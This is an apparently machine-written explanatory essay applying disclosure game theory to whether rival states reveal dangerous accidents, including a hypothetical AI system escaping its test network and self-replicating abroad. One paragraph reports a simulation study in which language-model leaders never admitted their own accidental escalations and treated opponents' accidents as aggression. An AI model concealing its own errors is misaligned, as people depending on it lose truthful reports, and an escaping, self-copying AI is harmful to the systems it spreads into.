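# Game-Theoretic Models of Voluntary Accident Disclosure Between Rival States

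## What decision does a state face after a dangerous accident?

A government often learns of a dangerous accident on its own territory, such as a reactor fire or a pathogen missing from a laboratory, before anyone abroad does. If the danger can cross the border, a foreign government with early warning could take precautions, but a rival could also use the news against the country that sent it. Voluntary accident disclosure means telling the rival anyway, when nobody can force the government to do so. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several models of this choice. Economists and political scientists built nearly all of them for other purposes, such as explaining how companies advertise quality, how countries report epidemics and why states go to war, so the models need some adjusting before they fit accidents between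 rivals.

### Two governments and an accident

In the simplest version of the game, the players are state A, which may have had an accident, and its rival, state B. Suppose an AI system being tested in one of A's laboratories has escaped its test network and is copying itself onto computers in other countries. A may not know this yet. Once it does, it can tell B (disclosure), say nothing (concealment), or wait and decide later. B sees either a report or silence, revises its estimate of the likelihood that an accident has happened, and then acts. It can protect itself, in this case by patching or disconnecting computers. It can also punish A with sanctions or exploit A's trouble for its own gain.

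The Soviet leadership was in A's position on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) is a translation of the working record of that day's meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. About a page of it includes much of what the models contain. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, pointed out that only a small circle of people knew. Andrei Gromyko asked for wording that would not cause panic. Anatoly Dobrynin said that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. The Soviet Union took almost three full days to admit the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Chernobyl Secrecy Fallout* (1986).

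Ignorance may explain some of that delay. The first official report to reach the Politburo, described in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., the reactor core was cooling and evacuation was unnecessary. This badly misdescribed the accident. The Soviet state was also divided. According to *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response, the civil defence organisation urged prompt measures to inform the population, while the Party and the KGB feared the accident's consequences. The models leave out such disagreements and treat A as a single decision-maker. This simplification is a real limitation whenever a model assumes that A "knows" something.

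### What A stands to lose

A loses D when its accident becomes known, through sanctions, blame or lost advantage. It gains h from giving a warning, through outside help or precautions by B that stop the runaway program from coming back. The calculation omits the damage A suffers whether or not it gives a warning, because that damage does not affect the choice. Only the relative sizes of D and h matter. In the invented accident, D = 10 and h = 2, so A's payoff from giving a warning is h − D = −8.

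If A conceals the accident, it loses nothing more unless others find out. They do so with probability q, the detection probability, and A then loses D plus a concealment penalty, F. A's expected loss from concealment is therefore q(D + F), which can exceed the loss from disclosure if q is high enough. We first assume that q is zero.

B also has a stake. Suppose that early precautions would save B 6, and that once B knows about the accident, it can gain another 4 by imposing sanctions that hold back a competitor. Suppose also that these sanctions cause all of A's loss of 10.

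| After an accident | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent and B takes no precautions | 0 | 0 |
| A warns; B protects itself and leaves A alone | 2 | 6 |
| A warns; B protects itself and punishes A | −8 | 10 |

Both governments prefer a warning without punishment to silence, but A will stay silent. If A warned B, B would get 6 by not punishing A and 10 by punishing it, so B would punish. A foresees this and says nothing, because it would get −8 from being punished and 0 from silence. B also gets 0, though it would have preferred 6.

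B has no way to bind itself beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, calls this a commitment problem. Two sides cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because one of them would later have a reason to break it. He was explaining why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would, but the structure is the same. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry compare, in a general setting, a receiver who chooses a reward after seeing the evidence with one who can commit to a reward policy in advance. Alternatively, A could make its warning conditional, so that B learns of the accident only if B has already bound itself. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a theoretical paper, identifies cases where conditional revelation achieves full cooperation and unconditional revelation cannot. But this requires a device that reliably enforces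 the condition, which rival governments lack.

A might not disclose even if it could trust B completely. Suppose 3 of the 10 that A loses by disclosing come from angry citizens and third countries, whom B doesn't control. Then even if B shows restraint, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 from disclosing, so it still prefers silence.

Suppose a government knows it cannot hide an accident forever but thinks there is an even chance that the alarm is false. If it announces today, its payoff is −8 if the accident is real and −10 if the alarm is false, since it then takes the blame and needs no help, for an average of −9. If it waits three days, its payoff is 0 if the alarm is false and −9 if the accident is real, because late help is worth only 1, for an average of −4.5. So even a government that intends to be honest can have a reason to wait a few days, at least if the risk of exposure in the meantime is small.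 To other states, this delay looks the same as a cover-up.

### What B makes of silence

A knows whether an accident happened and how bad it was, and B does not. This knowledge is A's private information. B must rely on a belief, which is the probability it assigns to an accident having happened. How B should revise that belief depends on A's strategy, a complete plan for what A would do if there had been an accident and what it would do if there had not.

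The revision follows Bayes' rule, and counting is the easiest way to see it. Imagine 100 months like the present one. From what B knows of A's laboratories, it reckons that 20 of them contain an accident. In the other 80 A has nothing to report and stays silent. Suppose also that B expects A to own up to half its accidents. Then 10 months bring a report and 90 bring silence, and 10 of the silent months hide an accident. After a month of silence, B should put the chance of an accident at 10/90, or about 11%, down from 20%. In symbols, with p for the starting probability and s for the share of accidents that A reports,

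P(accident given silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

How B interprets A's silence depends on how likely B thinks A is to disclose an accident. If A always disclosed accidents, silence would lower B's estimate of the probability of an accident from 20% to zero. If A never did, B would learn nothing from silence and its estimate would stay at 20%.

B's belief matters because B uses it to decide whether to take precautions. Suppose precautions against a danger that turns out not to exist reduce B's payoff by 3, through lost business and disconnected machines. If B thinks the danger is 20% likely to be real, precautions are worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2, so B does not take them. It would take them only if its belief exceeded one third.

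An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing course and the beliefs fit the strategies. The guess that A reports half its accidents fails this test, because each report leaves A 8 worse off than silence would. A would stop reporting, and B's 11% estimate after silence would then be wrong. In the equilibrium that remains, A never reports, B would punish a report if A made one, B's belief after silence stays at 20%, and B takes no precautions. In 20 months out of 100, B is then exposed to a danger it would have given something up to learn about. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, but an equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for both.

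### Whether A can prove it

So far B has believed A's report. Whether B should believe it depends on what evidence exists, which economists describe by listing the messages that each type of sender can send. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, give the example of a pianist. Someone who can play can either perform or send a message that anyone could send, while someone who cannot play can send only the second. A performance proves that a person can play, but people who cannot play have no way to prove it, because a pianist can always decline to perform.

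When an accident leaves good records, A can show B evidence that it happened, by handing over system logs or letting B's engineers examine an infected machine. A state that had no accident would have no such evidence. This is verifiable disclosure, in which A can withhold the report but cannot fake it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, reviews the theory of such situations, which economists call persuasion games, where sellers give buyers information that the buyers can verify. His opening example is a company showing investors an audited financial statement.

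A state that has had an accident can often offer its rival only words. A state trying to mislead can send the same message just as easily, which makes the message cheap talk. After Chernobyl, for example, early Soviet information put the dead at two. According to an American intelligence memo published by the National Security Archive, the whole intelligence community thought the figure "preposterous", but two people did die on the first day. American officials could not tell whether the figure was true, and Soviet secrecy had given them little reason to trust it.

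Sometimes B can see the event but not its cause. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises with language models as the leaders, and 18 of 21 games had at least one accidental escalation. The program privately notified a model when its own move had been an accident and prompted it to consider saying so. No model ever told its opponent that the move was unintended, and the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. These games are weak evidence about governments, but they isolate the difficulty, which is that an aggressor would also say its move was an accident.

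If state A has had no accident but its rival B suspects one, A has the harder task of proving that nothing happened. If A opens one laboratory to inspection, B can still suspect an accident at another. Unless the hazard reliably leaves traces that outsiders can measure, as a burning reactor does, a state hiding an accident may be able to send every message that an innocent one could.

Accident disclosure reverses the usual commercial situation, in which a seller with a good product typically has proof of its quality and wants to show it. A state that has had an accident has proof of it but strong reasons to hide it, while a state with a clean record wants to prove that record but often has no evidence to show.

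### Why a rival is not a customer

The economics of disclosure developed around firms, whose audiences can rely on institutions to check what they report. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, count a seller's own statement as disclosure only if others can verify it independently. American law has required public companies to file audited annual accounts since 1934, and after the Enron scandal the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped accounting firms from auditing and advising the same client. Dranove and Jin conclude that competition, reputation and outside monitoring do not necessarily keep certifiers honest. Rival states lack even these imperfect institutions, because they live under what Fearon and other scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority able to police agreements. No court will fine A for lying about its laboratory.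 F therefore comes from B and other governments, and its size depends on how willing they are to punish A.

B may also gain from A's loss, unlike a commercial buyer, who wants the seller's product to work. After Chernobyl, the leaders of seven industrialised countries, including the United States, offered the Soviet Union aid, which is a clear example of h. Meanwhile, in a memo summarised by the National Security Archive, Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council staff advised his superior against exploiting the disaster too openly, but added that "there are ways we can capitalize on this indirectly".

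The closest commercial parallel is probably a pair of competing sellers. Dranove and Jin note that the classic prediction that firms will reveal everything assumes, among other things, that competing sellers do not interact strategically. They cite Board (2008), which shows that two competitors may both keep quiet about quality even when disclosure is free, because openness can sharpen price competition. A may have even more reason to keep quiet, since it would be disclosing to its competitor rather than to customers.

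Unlike the furnace salesman and his customer, rival governments can trade places, so the one that receives a disclosure now may have to make one later. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, and either government could be the one sending an alert. B gains an extra 4 by punishing A, but that gain is less attractive if B may soon have an accident of its own to report. The game in the table leaves this out because it ends after one accident.

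## When does staying silent reveal an accident?

In the game of the two governments, A lost nothing by staying silent, because B left A alone unless A reported an accident. A real rival may instead impose a preemptive sanction, a restriction on a state that others suspect of hiding a hazard even though it has reported nothing. Silence then does A more harm as B grows more suspicious, and a state with a good record has a reason to prove it. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this can force bad records into the open as well, an argument called unraveling.

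### Five safety records

Suppose A's record for the past month falls into one of five levels, from no accident to a disaster. B imposes restrictions in proportion to the danger it believes it faces. When B knows the level, the restrictions reduce A's payoff by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. When B is unsure, they reduce it by the average of these amounts over the levels B thinks possible, weighted by their probability. As before, 80 months in 100 have no accident, and each of the four accident levels occurs in 5. Assume for now that A always knows its level and can prove it to B without spending anything, and ignore the benefit of a warning, h.

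If A stayed silent whatever its record, B would learn nothing from the silence and would impose restrictions that reduce A's payoff by 2.5, the average over all 100 months. In a month without an accident, A can avoid this loss by proving its record. But if A does so in every clean month, B can infer from silence that an accident of one of the four levels has happened, and A's loss from staying silent rises to 12.5. After a minor accident, A would then rather admit it and lose 5. Silence now implies one of the three worse levels, and the same reasoning applies to them.

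| Records still silent | Cost of silence | Cost to the mildest of them if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.5 | 0 |
| The four accidents | 12.5 | 5 |
| The three worst | 15 | 10 |
| The two worst | 17.5 | 15 |
| The disaster | 20 | 20 |

After a disaster A loses 20 whether it speaks or not. It may stay silent, but B will know exactly what the silence means.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument using a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Likewise, if A proves only that nobody died in a vague accident report, B should assume the worst accident in which nobody died.

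Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman and a buyer, using averages instead of a chain of steps. In our case, A can always show its evidence, so it never has to accept a response harsher than its record deserves. If B's estimates fit A's behaviour, they must also be right on average, so A's losses from the restrictions must total 250 over the 100 months. B therefore cannot treat any disaster too leniently, because it would then have to treat another month too harshly, and in that month A would show its evidence.

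### Do rival states meet the conditions?

*Module 4*, Jiang's lecture slides on what company managers tell investors, gives two conditions for unraveling. The manager must always have the information, and investors must know this. Disclosure must also cost nothing. Governments often don't meet the first condition, as the Politburo didn't after Chernobyl. If B thinks A may not know about an accident, A's silence has an innocent explanation.

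They also fail the second, since proving a record to a rival means letting its engineers into laboratories or computer systems. Suppose this access lowers A's payoff by 2. A clean A would still grant it, because silence lowers its payoff by 2.5. If access lowers the payoff by 3 instead, there are two equilibria. If B expects no state to open its laboratories, silence still lowers A's payoff by 2.5, so a clean A stays silent. If B expects clean states to open theirs, it takes silence as a sign of one of the two worst accidents. Silence then lowers A's payoff by 17.5, so a clean A grants access. The same two governments could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what they have come to expect of each other.

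A good reputation makes the first, silent equilibrium more likely. If accidents happened in only 2 months out of 100, silence would lower A's payoff by just 0.25, so even a small inconvenience would deter A from proving that it had no accident.

Grossman also assumes that the seller tells the truth, and that an outsider can confirm this for free. For example, a buyer can return a diamond if an objective party finds that it weighs less than the seller guaranteed. A rival state, however, can rely only on evidence that it can check itself.

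For silence to reveal an accident, the sender must also want the receiver to think as well of it as possible. This is usually true of a seller, but a rival state may want to look neither weak nor threatening. A spotless record could suggest that A's laboratories are doing nothing ambitious, which might invite pressure. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu 2022) gives an example in which the truth is a number from 1 to 5, the receiver tries to estimate it, and the sender wants the estimate to be 3. A sender whose number is 1 and a sender whose number is 5 can both gain by proving only that the number is 1 or 5, since the estimate will then fall somewhere in between, and neither has a reason to deviate.

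Finally, B must draw sceptical conclusions from silence and act on them. Milgrom's buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only unfavourable information. Experiments can test whether real people reason this way. Even a suspicious B may not act. In the earlier game, a 20% chance of an accident was too low for B to act, so a clean A would have gained nothing by proving its record, and unraveling would not have begun.

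Wu shows how far these assumptions about preferences can be relaxed. He proves that every equilibrium has full disclosure if the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action from the receiver, and if the receiver has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further increase in its action adds less to its payoff than the last. Earlier versions of the result also required another condition on the receiver's preferences, which Wu shows is unnecessary.

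Without diminishing marginal utility, silence may not reveal an accident. In another of Wu's examples, the receiver picks an action between −2 and 1, and the sender wants it as high as possible. The receiver picks 0.5 if it knows the state is good and −2 if it knows the state is bad. At even odds it picks 1, because intermediate actions are its worst options in the bad state. The sender therefore does better in either state if the receiver is uncertain. After an accident, a rival might similarly do better by either cooperating fully to contain the danger or cutting A off completely than by anything in between. Uncertainty could then push the rival towards full cooperation, and A would have no reason to resolve that uncertainty.

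### Proving that nothing happened

Unraveling starts with the state that has the best news, which here is that nothing happened (the first row of the table). The biggest obstacle is that A may be unable to prove this. A clean A then has to stay silent, and it still loses 2.5 by doing so. A state with a minor accident would lose 5 by admitting it, so it stays silent too, as do all the others. B therefore sees no evidence, even if every accident left perfect evidence.

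Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can verify both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he recognised was a strong assumption. A claim to a clean safety record is like the second statement, because it says that nothing has been left out. Milgrom also notes that a period without failure is good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. But B receives this news only if it would have seen a failure had one occurred.

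Suppose A has ten AI laboratories. Any accident happens at one of them, with equal probability, and leaves traces that inspectors are certain to find. If A chooses nine laboratories for B to inspect, B learns nothing, because A would leave out the one that had an accident, and B's estimate of the chance of an accident stays at 20%. If A has instead agreed in advance to let B choose the nine, inspectors would miss only 2 of the 20 accidents expected in 100 months. A clean result would then occur in those 2 months and in the 80 without an accident, so it lowers B's estimate to 2/82, or about 2%. B can rule out an accident only by inspecting all ten laboratories, and even that fails if A can clean up before the inspectors arrive.

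Shared logs could cover the time between visits. Suppose every laboratory in A keeps an automatic log of its experiments and network connections, and each hour sends B a short code computed from the log. The code does not reveal the log's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the entries later. After a month without an accident, A can open the full log and B can check it against the codes. If A cannot falsify entries when they are first recorded, a state that had an accident cannot produce an accident-free log that matches the codes. The first row of the table then holds again, and the other rows follow from it.

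Continuous monitoring, with B's own sensors running in A's laboratories, would go further. A would have to accept the sensors before it knew whether it would have an accident, and if it later switched one off, B would interpret that the same way as silence in the cases in the middle of the table.

All of this depends on B knowing about every laboratory. Suppose one accident in five happens at a site B has never heard of. A could then show clean logs for all its declared sites in 84 months out of 100, and 4 of those months would hide an accident, so B would still put the chance of an accident at about 5% after seeing clean logs. Silence would reveal accidents at declared sites but not at the secret one. If A had no accident, it would also gain less from sharing its logs, because it would still face restrictions that lower its payoff by about 0.6.

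In Grossman's model, a seller whose quality is too costly to verify can instead guarantee the product against a breakdown that everyone can see. Buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. Similarly, A could promise to compensate B for any damage that spreads from its laboratories, which would be cheap for a state that had nothing to hide. But the seller's guarantee works because a court can enforce it, and nobody could make A pay.

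### When the receiver sets the terms

A state that can prove everything may still have no reason to. In the table, a clean record brought relief from sanctions, but B might instead use what it learns to demand more. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a sender that can prove any true statement about itself to a receiver, who then chooses the terms of a deal. One application is a negotiation over policy in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it.

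Suppose A and B are negotiating joint safety rules, and B wants them as strict as possible. Only A knows its own ideal level of strictness. If the talks fail, there are no rules, which counts as a strictness of 0. If A proves that its ideal is 5, B will propose 10. That is as far from A's ideal as no rules at all, so A gains nothing from the deal. If A instead proves only that its ideal is 3, 4 or 5, and B considers these equally likely, a proposal of 6 is sure to pass, while 8 would pass two times in three and 10 one time in three. If B values rules in proportion to their strictness, it will propose 6, and a state whose ideal is 5 gets rules only 1 away from what it wanted. Whichever of the three ideals A has, it gains nothing by proving more, so partial disclosure does not unravel into full disclosure.

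Ali and his co-authors prove a general version of this. They assume that the sender never strictly gains by revealing everything, that the receiver, whatever the evidence, can suspect a "worst-case" type that no sender would want to be taken for, and that payoffs meet a continuity condition. They then compare the game with one in which the sender could commit beforehand to a rule for what the receiver learns. Any pair of payoffs that such a rule could produce can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium of the disclosure game. These equilibria range from full revelation to complete concealment. The paper also shows that the first assumption is essential. In an example that violates it, where the sender wants only to be thought of as highly as possible, full revelation is again the only outcome.

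Whether A's silence reveals an accident therefore depends largely on what B does with proof. If B lifts sanctions when A shows a clean record, A gains from showing it and the table applies. If B can use the information to push A to the point where A would rather walk away, the theorem applies, and the model no longer predicts whether A will disclose. Rivals could be in either position. B would often like to promise relief in return for proof, but that promise is also subject to the commitment problem.

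Being able to prove things can also hurt a state. In an insurance application, Ali and his co-authors find equilibria in which customers must disclose all their evidence and end up worse off than if disclosure were banned. A state that expected its rival to put it in the same position would have a reason to refuse shared logs from the start, even with a clean record.

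## Why do states stay silent when a rival cannot tell whether an accident happened?

Unraveling requires B to be sure that A knows its own safety record, and B rarely can be. Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt is enough to prevent full disclosure, even when evidence is perfect and costs nothing to show. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. In both papers, investors cannot tell whether a silent company manager knows nothing or knows something bad.

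### How ignorance covers for concealment

Suppose A's safety record is a number from 0 (a disaster) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely. Let p now stand for the probability that A knows its record. If A knows its record, it can prove it to B for free. If not, A can only stay silent, and it cannot prove its ignorance. The better B expects A's record to be, the better it treats A. When A is silent, B therefore responds to the average record across all the months in which A would be silent. A reveals any record better than that average and hides any worse one, so the average is the cutoff, t.

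In a share 1 − p of all months, A is silent because it knows nothing, and its record in those months averages 1/2. In a further share pt, A is silent because it knows that its record is below t, and those records average t/2. The cutoff must equal the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s now stands for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

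t = s / (1 + s).

| Probability that A knows its record | Cutoff t | Silent months in 100 | Months when A knows nothing | Months when A hides its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

When p is 0.99, A hides only the worst 9% of records, but it is concealing a record in nine of every ten silent months. B knows this but still cannot assume the worst. The average record behind silence is 0.09, so A does better by staying silent if its record is 0.02. Better knowledge at first makes concealment slightly more common. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, A hides its record more often because it more often has a record to hide.

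In the earlier example where access to laboratories cost 3, the two governments could end up in either of two equilibria. Here there is only one, and Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If there were two equilibrium cutoffs, A would do at least as well under the higher one whatever its record, and sometimes better, because silence would earn it better treatment. But B's estimates must be right on average under both cutoffs, so A's average treatment would have to be the same, which is a contradiction. Some concealment therefore occurs whatever the two governments expect of each other.

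Bad news from another source can lead a state to disclose a record it had withheld. Suppose p is 0.9 and B's own sensors show that A's record is below 0.5. The possible records now cover half the range, so the cutoff halves from 0.24 to 0.12. If A's record is 0.2, it stayed silent before but now wants to show that things are not as bad as B fears. Jung and Kwon point out that such a disclosure can reveal that the manager had been withholding information. If A expects such news, though, it may disclose less before the news arrives. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) finds that managers disclose less when they must decide before outside news of doubtful truth arrives than when no such news is coming.

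### When an accident either happened or did not

B may care mainly about a single fact, such as whether a dangerous program has escaped, rather than A's position on a scale. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 10% each month, A learns of 80% of accidents, and A cannot prove that nothing happened. In 100 months there are 10 accidents on average, and A knows about 8 of them. If A reported all 8, it would be silent in the other 92 months, 2 of which would contain an accident it had missed. After a silent month, B would then put the chance of an accident at 2/92, or about 2%. If A reported none, B's estimate would stay at 10%.

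B's suspicion of an accident therefore cannot exceed 10%, which is too low to make A disclose one. Suppose A loses 10 from B's restrictions when B is certain of an accident, and proportionally less when B only suspects one. A then loses at most 1 by staying silent. If A reports, it loses 10 but receives help, worth 2 in the earlier example, for a net loss of 8. A would prefer to report only if the help were worth more than 9. Even the loss of 1 assumes that B responds to slight suspicion with a preemptive sanction. In the earlier game, B took no precautions until its suspicion passed one third.

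A also has more reason to hide an accident when B expects it to be honest. If B expected A to report every accident it knew of, silence would lower A's payoff by only about 0.2. Suppose help is worth 9.5, so that reporting lowers A's payoff by 0.5 overall. A would then hide an accident if B expected it always to report, but would report if B expected it never to. In equilibrium, A reports about two thirds of the accidents it knows of. This keeps B's suspicion at 5%, so silence also lowers A's payoff by 0.5.

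Shared logs would change these numbers, because A could then prove a clean record whenever it knew it had one. Suppose A knows its record in 80% of months, whether or not there was an accident. It can then prove a clean record in 72 months out of 100. If it reports no accidents, 10 of the 28 silent months contain one, and B's suspicion after silence rises to 36%. That is enough for B to take precautions, but A still loses only 3.6 by staying silent, compared with 8 by reporting. If A knew its record in 99% of months, reporting no accidents would raise B's suspicion to 92%, so A would do better to report about two-thirds of the accidents it knew of and hide the rest. B's suspicion after silence would then be 80%, and A would lose 8 whether it reported or stayed silent.

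Here B is unsure how much A could know. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who can run extra experiments in private and show only the favourable results. If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments, the sender can prove it has hidden nothing by showing that many results, running some uninformative experiments if necessary to reach the total. If the receiver doesn't know the maximum, it may suspect that results are hidden and find the sender's evidence less persuasive. A numbered register of A's safety investigations would likewise help A show that it had hidden nothing, but only if B knew how many entries the register should have.

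### When disclosure itself is expensive

A may also stay silent when B is certain that A knows its record, if disclosure is costly. In 1983 Verrecchia modeled a manager who pays a cost, c, to disclose any information, good or bad. If A faces the same cost, it discloses only if its record is above a cutoff T, where T − c equals the average of the records below T. If records are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. A therefore hides any record below 0.2 if c is 0.1, and never discloses if c is 0.5 or more.

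*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines this cost with B's doubt about what A knows. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, its equation gives a cutoff of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for doubt alone and 0.20 for cost alone. The paper also shows that the doubt and cost models are both special cases of a model in which only the sender can observe the cost. A government that doesn't know its record is like one with an infinite disclosure cost.

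Verrecchia was thinking partly of information that others could use against the company. In one of his examples, quoted in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), Chrysler's union resisted wage concessions after the chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved. A rival state has at least as much opportunity to exploit what it learns, and the harm to A does not depend on a share price. To prove how a program escaped, A might have to show B how the program works. The assumption that c is the same whatever A discloses fits less well, because admitting a minor fault may reveal fewer secrets than explaining a major one.

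Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive disclosure costs if very bad outcomes are common enough. Suppose B knows that A has had an accident, and A will lose at least 5 once B knows how bad it was. Suppose also that, for an accident of any size, the average loss from accidents at least that bad is twice as large. If A stays silent after an accident that would make it lose 5, B treats it as an average accident and A loses 10. If proof costs 3, A would rather prove what happened and lose 8 in total. The same reasoning then applies to each worse accident in turn. But it requires punishments that grow without limit as B's fears grow, and a rival that has already cut off trade has few further penalties short of force.

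### When A also wants B to be careful

After a serious accident, A may care about more than looking as good as possible. If the escaped program could spread back into A's computers, A will also want B to take precautions, though perhaps weaker ones than B would choose.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) studies senders with a wide range of preferences. It proves that if the receiver is unsure whether the sender knows the truth, full disclosure is almost never an equilibrium, even when the two sides' interests mostly agree. What the sender hides depends on how closely the response it wants from the receiver follows the facts.

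Suppose accidents range in severity from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst and every value is equally likely. A knows the severity half the time. B sets the strength of its precautions equal to the severity it expects, and A wants them to be 0.1 below the actual severity. In equilibrium, B responds to silence with precautions of 0.52. When A knows the severity, it hides accidents between 0.52 and 0.72 and reports all others, including the worst. After an accident of severity 0.9, for example, A wants precautions of 0.8. If A reports it, B sets precautions of 0.9, which is closer to what A wants than the 0.52 it would get by staying silent.

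More generally, A hides a middle range if, as accidents get worse, the precautions it prefers increase more than half as fast as those B prefers. A sender that only wants to look good hides the worst news instead. Hummel and colleagues cite studies of American companies that warned investors of extremely bad news more often than of moderately bad news. Those companies also faced lawsuits if investors were surprised, so the studies are only indirect evidence about governments. But the result about hiding a middle range doesn't depend on a share price, and it fits accidents that could hurt both states.

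### When A cannot predict B's reaction

A may not know whether B would respond to an accident by helping or by taking advantage. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows how this uncertainty can keep a sender quiet. Suppose that reporting a serious accident is equally likely to bring A a gain of 8 from B's help or a loss of 8 from B's exploitation, and that A is risk-averse and counts losses twice as heavily as gains. The report is then worth (8 − 16)/2 = −4 to A. If A says nothing and B thinks there is a 10% chance of an accident, B's help or exploitation is a tenth as strong, so silence is worth −0.4 and A prefers it. After a minor accident, a report would bring A a gain or loss of only 0.5. That report is worth −0.25, which is better than silence, so A prefers to report.

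If A were indifferent to risk, the report and silence would both be worth zero. In *Silence is Safest*, their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the paper, Bond and Zeng explain that uncertainty about the audience does not sustain silence without risk aversion, because senders could still be ranked by how much they expect to gain from disclosing, and unraveling would follow. In their model, senders with very good or very bad news stay silent, and those with middling news disclose. They point to business schools, where top schools are least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools are most likely to.

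This argument does not require a market, and it probably applies more strongly to governments than to companies, because a leader who faces sanctions or removal from office cannot spread the risk. By the same reasoning, B could probably encourage reports just by being predictable, even if its response were no milder on average.

### Why a later report can look better

In the models so far, A has one chance to speak. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. Suppose A may learn an accident's cause and how far the accident has spread, but tells B only the cause. B will think better of A if A reports the cause on the second day rather than the first.

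In a hypothetical example, the spread has a score from 0 (worst) to 100, and A reports the cause on the first day but never mentions the spread. B considers 20 equally likely cases. In 10 of them, A doesn't know the spread, and B expects an average score of 50. In another 5, A knows the score is 30 and hides it, and in the last 5, A hides a score of 10. The average over all 20 cases is 35.

If A reports the cause on the second day instead, B can rule out some cases. A government that knew on the first day that the spread scored 30, but didn't yet know the cause, would have reported the spread then. If that removes all five cases with a score of 30, the remaining 15 average about 37. Whatever A might still be hiding is therefore worse on average, but B now thinks A is less likely to be hiding anything. Guttman and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first.

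This result depends heavily on its financial setting. The manager wants a high average share price over the two periods, and delay doesn't change what the company is worth. After an accident, delay can make matters worse, because the program spreads, B's precautions save less, and B has reason to resent the wait. The result may still apply to an accident that is already contained. A's motive for waiting is also realistic, since a government with one bad fact may hope to find a better one to release with it.

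### When silence may be found out

Marinovic and Varas add the threat of exposure. In their model, a manager privately sees whether a company is in good or bad condition and can disclose it at any time. The manager must pay to prove good condition but can admit bad condition for free. Outside news may reveal bad condition at any moment, and a manager who has stayed silent then pays a penalty.

If investors expected the manager to admit bad news at a certain moment, silence at that moment would convince them that all was well. The share price would jump, so the manager would want to stay silent. In equilibrium, the manager therefore confesses at random rather than with certainty at a predictable time, unless the expected penalty is so large that hiding the news is never worthwhile.

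The model applies to A if the company's bad condition stands for a lasting hazard in A's laboratories. Suppose such a hazard arises at a rate of 0.2 a year, and outsiders expose a hidden one at the same rate. Exposure harms A as much as three years of B's full trust would benefit it, so hiding a hazard carries an expected loss of 0.6 a year. B's trust, measured as the probability that A has no hazard, starts at 1 and falls while A is silent. After a little more than three years it reaches 0.6. From then on, A's gain from B's trust equals its expected loss from hiding, so A is willing either to hide a hazard or to confess it. It confesses at a rate of 0.3 a year, which keeps B's trust at 0.6 until a confession or an exposure. Without the threat of exposure, A's silence would not reassure B, and trust would keep falling.

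Marinovic and Varas find this pattern when good news is expensive to prove. This fits A, which may be unable to prove that it has no hazard. The steady 0.6 depends more on the share price. A manager benefits every day from a high price, which moves smoothly with investors' beliefs. B might change how it treats A only when its suspicion passes some threshold, in which case A would gain nothing from small differences in trust. The reasoning about predictable confessions still holds, because even a government with something to hide can stay silent.

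If the hazard can go away by itself, A waits longer. In a version of the model where a company can recover, the manager keeps delaying bad news even after the immediate risks outweigh the benefits, hoping that there will soon be nothing to confess. A government might do the same while its engineers try to shut a program down. B can't tell when A is withholding information, so Verrecchia's objection that rational traders would infer bad news once withholding became apparent doesn't apply here. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) raises the related concern that even though heavy penalties make managers less likely to hide very bad news, investors still cannot tell whether they are getting early warnings of milder trouble.

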